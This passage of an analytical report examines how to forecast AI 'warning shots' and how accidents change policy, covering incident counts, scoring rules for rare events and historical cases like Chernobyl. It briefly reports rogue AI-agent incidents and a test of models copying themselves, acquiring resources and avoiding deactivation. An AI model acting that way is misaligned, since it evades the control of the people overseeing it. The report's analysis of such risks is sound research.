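Meanwhile, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. A forecaster who relied on those entries would have seen a sixfold increase, even though total harm had grown by about two-thirds and the average conversation had become safer. The harm estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

The OECD uses a simpler adjustment, measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. Its *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is increasing but this share is stable. The share is a weak substitute for data on use, because journalists' interests change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incident coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain share over time, some lose it, and others come and go.

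The mix of incidents is a bigger problem for forecasting warning shots. In Voice&Data's count for 2025, 179 of the 346 incidents involved impersonating people with synthetic voices, images or video. A surge in celebrity scams is almost no help in predicting infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, the sources of harm that the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters named most often. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for AI-related cyberattacks, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

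Counts also give every incident the same weight. The entries from May to July 2026 include both a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system.

Researchers have started to rate the severity of recorded incidents. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a language-model system that rates each entry in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. *RiskNet* (2026), a separate dataset built from news stories, also labels incidents by level of risk. These ratings should help, but their accuracy is limited by that of the underlying reports, and MIT treats the patterns in its own data as only indicative.

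Even with perfect ratings, the worst events would be too rare for a forecaster to estimate their likelihood by counting them. The forecaster has to fit a curve to smaller incidents and extend it into the *tail*, the range of rare and very severe events. A common choice is a power law, in which the number of incidents with at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). A larger α means severe incidents are rarer.

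Suppose that 40 AI incidents a year kill at least one person. That number and the values of α in the table are invented.

| α | Expected incidents a year with at least 50 deaths | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 43% |
| 2.0 | 0.016 | 8% |

With 40 fatal incidents, the standard error of α is roughly α/√40, or 0.24 if α is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0, which covers every value of α in the table. So a full year of accurately recorded deaths would not be enough to distinguish near-certainty from an 8% chance. More years of data would narrow the range, but only if the same curve still fit as AI systems and their uses changed.

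New capabilities also create kinds of events that have never happened before, so there is no past trend to extrapolate. If an AI capability has existed for T years without causing a certain kind of disaster, and the rate of such disasters is constant, then a rate above about 3/T a year is implausible, because it would give less than a 5% chance of no disasters in that time. After two years, this rules out only rates above 1.5 a year, so the chance of a disaster in the next five years could still be anywhere from almost zero to more than 99%.

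### Near misses as data

Near misses can help forecasters estimate the likelihood of disasters because they should be much more common. Suppose that AI agents create a dangerous situation 200 times a year and that a final safeguard normally prevents harm. If the safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, the expected rate is 0.2 disasters a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one in five years. If it fails once in 10,000 times, the chance is about 10%. A year with 200 near misses and no disasters is consistent with both rates, since it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Forecasters therefore also need to know how the safeguard works and what could defeat it.

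Mengesha and colleagues name aviation and nuclear power among the industries where systematic incident monitoring has improved safety, and they argue that AI lacks the institutions for consistent reporting. The existing databases are a poor substitute. At the time of their study, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and only 5,312 hazards. If near misses are more common than accidents, most of them must be missing from the monitor. Its hazards also include any event that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not it came close.

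AI companies probably hold much better data. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, when the AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,700 entries. But companies can be slow to find or publish even serious incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two such cases that OpenAI labelled "critical". To turn company logs into a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted and how the companies had changed their safeguards after each near miss.

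## How well such forecasts have done

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from questions about how fast AI systems improve. Very few forecasts of harm from AI have resolved, and there is almost no evidence on forecasts of how governments or the public respond. This gap is serious because someone who predicts capabilities well could still be poor at predicting accidents or how people will react to them.

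### Forecasts of AI progress

The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and gave 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI. The AI questions were about capability, mostly as measured by benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems.

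Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
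| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would give a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, and a group that misjudged that would probably miss all of them. If the four count as one result of average strength, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

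Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

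A more recent test covers a single year. The AI Digest, a website with a monthly newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast AI developments in 2025, and the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the results. The median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
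| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The worst miss was on Cybench. The best score was 35% when people made their forecasts, and they expected it to rise by 27 percentage points, but it rose by 47. This miss matters for warning shots because LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks among the most likely sources of a harm event. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggests two causes. Some people ignored the trend and reasoned that the test was hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting how companies behave.

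The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models, so the results depend on the developer's own judgment of capability. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in cybersecurity risk, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

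Only one question came close to testing the response to AI. It asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% the year before. The forecasters, a group that expected unusually fast AI progress, had overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question, and Epoch AI suspects that people just picked round numbers. But if forecasters of warning shots share this tendency, they will overestimate how likely people are to notice a warning shot and respond to it.

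### Disasters that did not happen

In nearly all of the few resolved forecasts of harm, the event did not happen. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs...* (2023), on an attack before 2025 in which large language models played an important part, resolved No, with the forecast from its 132 participants at 0.4%. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred, on whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion would occur and be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, also resolved No, with the forecast at 0.5%. A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative on attacks against critical infrastructure in G20 countries closed at 4% in June 2026, and the event had not happened.

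These numbers are the last forecasts before each question closed, when very little time was left for anything to happen, so they are less impressive than they look. The community's score on the infrastructure question gives a better idea of what people thought earlier. Metaculus' baseline score averages over the life of the question, and is 0 for a constant forecast of 50% and 100 for complete certainty in the right answer. The page for the question by dschwarz and will_aldred shows a score of 95.1. That implies a typical forecast of about 3% over the 19 months.

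The outcome is weak evidence of how accurate a forecaster was. Under the same formula, someone who said 1% throughout would have scored 98.6, and someone who said 5% would have scored 92.6. Both would look excellent, although the second thought the disaster five times as likely.

### Why rare events resist scoring

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance to every AI disaster on a long list of questions, and another gives 5%. Each time nothing happens, the outcome was slightly more probable on the first forecaster's view, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.95. After n independent questions with no disaster, the evidence favours the 1% forecaster by

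(0.99 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ to 1

If one forecaster gives each disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, it takes 73 questions without a disaster for the evidence to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1, since ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 72.6. A single disaster favours the 5% forecaster by 5 to 1, which cancels about 39 uneventful questions.

A forecaster who correctly gives each disaster a 1% chance still has a 52% chance of seeing at least one across the 73 questions. If exactly one occurs, the forecaster needs 113 questions in total to get back to odds of 20 to 1. Nobody has a list of resolved AI disaster questions anywhere near that long.

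Tournaments usually summarise performance with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The most common, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, is the Brier score. It is the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts of OpenAI's three risk levels score about 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

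The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The two rules treat the imaginary forecasters as follows:

| Score on one question | 1% forecaster | 5% forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no disaster | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Brier, disaster | 0.9801 | 0.9025 | 0.0776 |
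| Logarithmic, no disaster | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Logarithmic, disaster | 4.61 | 3.00 | 1.61 |

After 73 uneventful questions, the average Brier scores are still 0.0001 and 0.0025, which both look perfect on a scale from 0 to 1. The Brier score depends on how many percentage points a forecast is from the true chance, so forecasting 1% when the true chance is 5% worsens the score, on average, by exactly as much as forecasting 48% when the true chance is 52%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake about 13 times as heavily as the second.

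Switching scores does not produce more evidence, and on a list of only rare events the two rules behave quite similarly. They differ more when a tournament mixes rare events with ordinary questions. Suppose two people forecast an ordinary event at 70% and 60%, and it happens. Under the Brier score, that one question separates them by as much as 29 questions about disasters that don't happen would separate the 1% and 5% forecasters. Under the logarithmic score, it counts for fewer than four such questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same weakness, warning that Brier scores put too much weight on questions with a high base rate.

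Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for very low probabilities. Its main drawback is the infinite penalty for anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. *Scoring Rules* notes that this may tempt people to report more cautious figures than they believe, even though reporting their true beliefs still gives the best score on average. Forecasters who did this for AI disasters would overstate tiny risks.

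Counting correct answers is much worse than either rule. In 1884 an American army sergeant, John Park Finley, reported that more than 96% of his 2,803 predictions of whether a tornado would occur were correct. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, point out that he would have scored 98.2% by never predicting a tornado. Yet Finley did have skill, because he correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

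Ebert and Milne prefer the Peirce skill score, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the share of events that the forecaster caught. For Finley, that gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52, and someone who never predicts a tornado gets zero. The score can't be calculated for a disaster that has never happened, because the first fraction would be 0/0.

Waiting for a disaster and then checking who predicted it can favor alarmists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecaster and an alarmist who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the alarmist's was 6.96. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, however, the alarmist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. After a major AI disaster, journalists will look for people who predicted it, and some of those people will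 have predicted one every year. It is fairer to score all of a person's forecasts, including those for years in which nothing happened.

### Using earlier events as indicators

Because disasters are too rare to provide many tests of forecasts, some have proposed scoring people on short-run indicators, which are earlier and more common events that may be linked to the disaster being forecast. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines estimates of unlikely catastrophes, proposes a related test. If a risk estimate also implies how often smaller disasters should happen, their actual frequency can show whether the theory behind the estimate is compatible with the facts.

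The paper's main warning is that any such estimate holds only if the argument behind it is right. Suppose that an argument puts a risk at 0.1%, that there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

which is six times the original estimate, nearly all of it from the chance of being wrong. A record of small incidents that match the theory would lower that 5%. Incidents help less if large disasters have different causes from small ones, as they well may with AI.

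The evidence for short-run indicators is discouraging so far. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Their scores are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to trust the worried forecasters or the relaxed ones. This could change when the next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by the team behind the tournament, lists the value of the XPT's early-warning indicators as a topic still to be studied.

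### Questions that resolve together

The calculation with 73 questions assumes that they are independent, and AI disaster questions are usually not. One major attack could have turned both of the Metaculus cyber questions to Yes, and both resolved No over largely the same months. A standard approximation from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

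n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 73 questions are worth about nine, and no number of extra questions could be worth more than ten.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* is part of a growing literature on training language models to forecast. These systems can answer thousands of questions on different subjects, but making more forecasts does not create more disasters to score them against. A system trained on thousands of events, most of which never happened, could also learn to give every unusual event a chance near zero, and its scores would look good for years.

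Testing these systems on past events is also difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how information leaks between questions. A model that learns who won an election can work out who won the earlier primary without forecasting anything. A training question about how Congress responded to a particular cyberattack would reveal that the attack took place. Until AI systems have a long record on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, their forecasts of warning shots deserve at least as much suspicion as human ones.

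### Disputes over criteria and wording

Whether an event counts as an AI disaster can depend on a judgement about its cause. In the comments on the Manifold market about an incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, one trader suggested that such an incident might already have occurred, if a chatbot had written the faulty code in a CrowdStrike security update. The market's creator said he would hesitate to blame AI fully if a person had reviewed and submitted the code. He also planned to cancel the question for any year that had borderline incidents but no clear one. Cancelling may be fair to traders, but it removes years with disputed attribution from the record, and forecasters could probably learn most about warning shots from those years.

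Stricter rules reduce arguments but can exclude relevant events. A trader in another Manifold market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, complained that nothing would ever count as "directly and unambiguously" caused by AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative excluded attacks that defenders blocked and most disruptions shorter than two hours, so a question could still have resolved as No after a near miss that frightened a government. This happens with policy questions too, and a government directive in June 2026 narrowly missed the criteria of a LEAP question.

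Karger and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts on questions that have no agreed answer, or won't have one for decades. Under *reciprocal scoring*, organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, so that everyone gets a score within days. The researchers say these scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least in the short run, but admit that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

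Questions about other people's answers are easy to misread. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the first version of the report presented this as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) criticised the question, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described the problem with treating a share of votes as a probability. The institute corrected the wording.

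The two quantities can be far apart. If the panel would vote unanimously for whichever scenario came true, an expected vote of 23% would indeed mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. But suppose that 80% of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it anyway if it did not. The chance p then has to satisfy

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.23

which gives p = 5%. The error affected the scenario question, and it gives no particular reason to doubt LEAP's harm forecast, which asked directly for a probability.

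The answer format can have an even larger effect when the probabilities are tiny. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* also cites a survey question that gave the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, for comparison and got a median answer of 1 in 15 million. People who aren't given such examples rarely think in those units. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. This problem affects a forecast of 62% for a harm event by 2050 much less than one of 0.08% for a global catastrophe.

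### Who makes the forecasts, and whether they persuade each other

Volunteers for AI surveys tend to have strong views about AI. In the AI Digest survey, which recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, half the participants expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views did not seem to affect accuracy much. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later. That is reassuring about capability forecasts, but the survey had almost no questions on harm or policy, where these views could still bias forecasts.

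If each camp has selected itself, one remedy is to have the camps argue with each other. The XPT rewarded participants for persuading each other, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports minimal convergence. A follow-up project brought together 22 people from a worried group, which put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.1%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that they largely came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their minds.

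The project also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. The best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. But they gave this only a 1% chance, so to be consistent they would have to lower their estimate only slightly, to 0.091%, if it did not happen before 2030.

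This suggests that one well-chosen test result is unlikely to settle the argument, though it also shows that the sceptics had committed to reacting to some evidence. Attempts at persuasion seem better at revealing why people disagree than at making them agree. Much of the disagreement here was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

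### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an AI-driven attack on hospitals within a year at 30%. Officials believe the forecast and pay for better defences, which cut the chance to 5%, and no attack happens. The analyst's Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better), while a colleague who said 5% and persuaded nobody to act scores 0.0025. The useful forecast looks worse because people acted on it. If officials stop listening to the analyst as a result, a later attack becomes more likely.

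Companies and governments are supposed to read forecasts of warning shots and respond, so this problem will be common. Karger and colleagues write that "it would be poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable trainwreck", and suggest measuring how much a policy would reduce the risk:

P(event | no policy) − P(event | policy)

In the hospital example, this is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. The analyst makes two conditional forecasts, but only the one whose condition comes true can be scored in the ordinary way. If officials improve the defences, nobody can check the 30% forecast, which assumed they would not.

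Forecasts of what will happen if a government adopts a policy can also mislead. Governments are more likely to act when the danger already looks serious, so a forecaster may give a higher chance of attack if the government acts than if it doesn't, even when the action helps. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, whatever the circumstances. That makes the question clearer but also hypothetical, so they would score the answers by comparing teams with each other.

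Forecasters can extend conditional questions into a tree, which branches according to whether each earlier event happens. A tree for the hospital attack might start with whether a model passes a hacking test, followed by whether its developer restricts access. Splitting a forecast this way keeps each probability in a range that people can handle and shows which events would change the final forecast most. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with such trees for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. There is still little direct evidence that the trees improve decisions. In 2022 Karger and colleagues assumed that the best trees would make risk reduction about 10% more effective, but called their figures guesswork.

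## When an accident changes policy

For decades, political scientists have studied the last two links of the chain, the policy window and the response, after events such as oil spills and school shootings. Their work helps explain why some shocking events change the law and others don't, but it gives no reliable base rate for AI.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon developed his account of policy windows from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He describes three streams that run mostly independently. The *problem stream* contains the conditions that people think governments should address. The *policy stream* contains proposals that specialists have worked out in enough detail to look feasible. The *politics stream* consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the people who hold office.

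An accident mainly affects the problem stream. It can suddenly make a neglected danger look urgent, but somebody still has to connect the danger to a proposal while people are paying attention. Kingdon calls people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*. Many of them have promoted the same proposal for years and will present it as the right response to almost any event that fits it.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government chose much of its response before it had an official account of what had gone wrong. Congress soon passed the USA Patriot Act. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the political right already wanted many of the act's provisions. The national commission on the attacks started work more than a year later and reported in 2004, by which time the act was already law and the new Department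 of Homeland Security was open.

A policy window can also open without an accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, European legislators amended their draft AI Act, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. But the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had drawn attention and some domestic proposals were ready, but there was no treaty ready to adopt, and few governments wanted one.

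### How often disasters change policy

Since the 1990s, Birkland has studied *focusing events*, Kingdon's term for shocks that suddenly draw attention to a problem. He uses the term more narrowly than Kingdon did, for events that happen at a particular time and place. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards.

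Concentrated harm gets more attention than scattered harm. A plane crash can dominate the policy agenda even though road accidents kill far more people, and two crashes close together have more effect than either would alone. This is another reason to doubt that slow, cumulative losses from AI will serve as warning shots.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds both successes and failures in the policies that followed. His *Lessons of Disaster* examines whether governments learn anything when they change policy after an event, or just repeat old mistakes. By 2019 Birkland was more cautious about his theory. He had assumed that an event clarifies what caused a problem, but now thought that it often leads to more explanations. He writes that there is no guarantee an event will change anything.

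After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and poor funding for violence prevention. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. Birkland explains this mostly by what Congress was able to do. Congress has limited constitutional power over entertainment and doesn't run schools, and the gun lobby could block gun control. A legislature responding to an AI accident will also tend to use the powers it already has, whatever the investigators conclude.

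Case studies like these can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because researchers tend to choose cases in which something happened. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries over eight years. Under a United Nations programme, the countries had graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, such as early warning. The researchers measured how much each country's average grade changed from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared that change with the country's exposure to floods, storms and other natural hazards in the first period, relative to its long-term average.

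About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those hit harder by disasters did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan had both suffered disasters that were unusually deadly by their own historical standards, but Chile's average grade rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

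This result calls for some caution because governments graded themselves, and one that has just lived through a disaster may grade more harshly. Floods and storms are also familiar, so a new kind of AI accident could teach officials more. But anyone who expects severe harm to reliably improve preparation needs to explain why it apparently didn't here.

### Five accidents and the treaties that sometimes followed

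International agreements are harder to get than domestic reforms, because several governments have to want the same thing at once. A historical comparison made with AI in mind proposes five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a warning shot:

- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
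- A workable solution is ready.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A film about a similar accident and a cover-up had opened 12 days earlier, and officials contradicted one another. A presidential commission led to reforms of operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other countries studied the accident but saw its causes as American failings that the US could fix. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expanded its voluntary safety reviews, but governments did not negotiate a treaty.

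A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The IAEA already had the technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without the IAEA, governments would have had to find a forum that both sides in the Cold War trusted, which could have taken years.

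The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps partly because the obvious treaties already existed. Birkland notes that the accident reopened the debate about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, where countries came to different conclusions.

Most of the work to protect the ozone layer came before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and sprays, could destroy ozone, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers reported the hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had already laid the diplomatic groundwork for a treaty. DuPont, a major CFC producer, came to support controls once it expected to profit from substitutes. The Reagan administration, which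 usually opposed regulation, backed a strong treaty, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these accidents, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. Governments still took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, does not include the United States, and left important questions about sharing pathogens unresolved. Meanwhile, rich countries had bought up vaccines for their own populations, and a dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory added to the mistrust between the United States and China.

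The table grades the cases on the five conditions. Several of the grades are debatable.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Favourable politics | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | Voluntary measures |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding protocol in two years |
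| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed origin | Yes | No | Partly | Weak agreement after five years |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Limited | Weak | Already in force | Non-binding plan |

The conditions fit these five cases fairly well, but the cases can't show whether having a suitable institution matters, because all five had one. The argument that it matters depends on imagining what would have happened after Chernobyl without the IAEA. This is plausible, since states took nine years to negotiate the Convention on the Law of the Sea. But a group of governments finished the treaty banning landmines in 14 months, using a process they set up themselves.

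Political incentives are also hard to judge separately from the result. If governments sign a treaty, their incentives look favourable in hindsight, and if they don't, it is easy to find a rivalry that explains why. This is close to Gwern's complaint about warning shots. To avoid this, someone would have to rate the incentives before knowing the outcome.

The comparison has only five cases, which can show at most five of the 32 possible combinations of its five yes-or-no conditions. The cases were chosen partly because people who work on AI governance often mention them. Three of the five ended in binding agreements, but 60% would be a poor base rate because famous accidents are more likely to have changed something. In the comparison, the conditions are offered only as a rough guide.

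None of the conditions seems strictly necessary either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still testing whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. The COVID-19 agreement went ahead despite bad politics, though it took longer and achieved less. Governments agreed to the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without any disaster. So the conditions probably predict how quickly governments will reach an agreement and how strong it will be better than they predict whether there will be one.

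AI falls short on most of these conditions. No international body for AI yet has both the IAEA's technical expertise and its standing among rival governments, and the leading AI powers see each other as competitors. Investigators may also struggle to separate a model's behaviour from the choices of the company that deployed it or the person who misused it. An accident whose effects crossed borders would meet one condition, but the others would still have to be arranged quickly.

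An accident that produces no treaty can still make a later treaty easier to reach. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world copied the inspections and safety-data sharing that the American industry had adopted after Three Mile Island. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a near miss, led to a hotline between Moscow and Washington and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. Broader arms control agreements followed in 1968 and 1972.

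### Do the first three days decide what an event means?

Some people who want to prepare for AI warning shots say that the first 48 to 72 hours largely determine how the public will understand an event. They cite research on framing, which is how news reports suggest a cause and a remedy by emphasizing some parts of a story. An *episodic* frame presents a single case, such as one faulty model, while a *thematic* frame presents the case as part of a wider pattern. On this view, the event may fail to serve as a warning if the episodic frame dominates coverage in the first three days.

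The research supports only part of this. Shanto Iyengar's book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, the classic source for the distinction, reports experiments in which people watched differently framed television news stories and then answered questions about who was responsible for social problems. Experiments like these can show that a frame influences the people who see it, but not that the frame becomes fixed within three days, because they don't follow one event as the coverage develops.

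There is also evidence that frames can change late. *Mediating the Red Zone* examines coverage of the American football player Ray Rice, whose assault on his fiancée became a national story in 2014. Sports media at first treated the assault largely as one man's conduct. The sports network ESPN began to discuss the wider culture after other outlets had done so. This is only one case, and new footage of the assault came out months after the first reports, but an AI investigation could also uncover new evidence months after an accident.

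Birkland expects explanations to vary most in the first days, then narrow gradually as people discover which proposals are legal and politically possible. The arguments over explanations can continue in legislative hearings long after the first week. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups told Congress about specific spills, while oil companies preferred to discuss spills in general. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was keen to discuss the accident because it could argue that its layers of safety equipment had worked. AI companies will be able to make the same argument whenever a safeguard stops an incident from getting worse.

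The attacks of September 2001 are better evidence that early framing can last. From the start, political leaders and the popular media presented them as an assault on America and its values, much more than as a failure of airport security. That frame persisted even though specialists kept arguing about issues such as screening and cockpit doors.

People may well settle on a broad interpretation early when an event is dramatic and its meaning seems obvious. The 72-hour figure is much more doubtful, and for AI it isn't clear when the 72 hours would start. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about Chernobyl for most of the first 48 hours, and Soviet officials did not give a full account until August. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI apparently needed about a week to find out what its models had done. Being ready to explain an event quickly is probably useful, but someone who misses the first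 three days may still be able to influence policy.

### How the aim changes what counts as success

In mid-2026, a group of writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot:

1. **Likely:** it is plausible that the event will happen.
2. **Timely:** it happens early enough for people to prevent the larger danger.
3. **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
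4. **Sudden:** people experience it as a single moment.
5. **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what its audience thought plausible.
6. **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI was materially involved, whether or not it was.
7. **Producing backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development.
8. **Response available:** a worked-out policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

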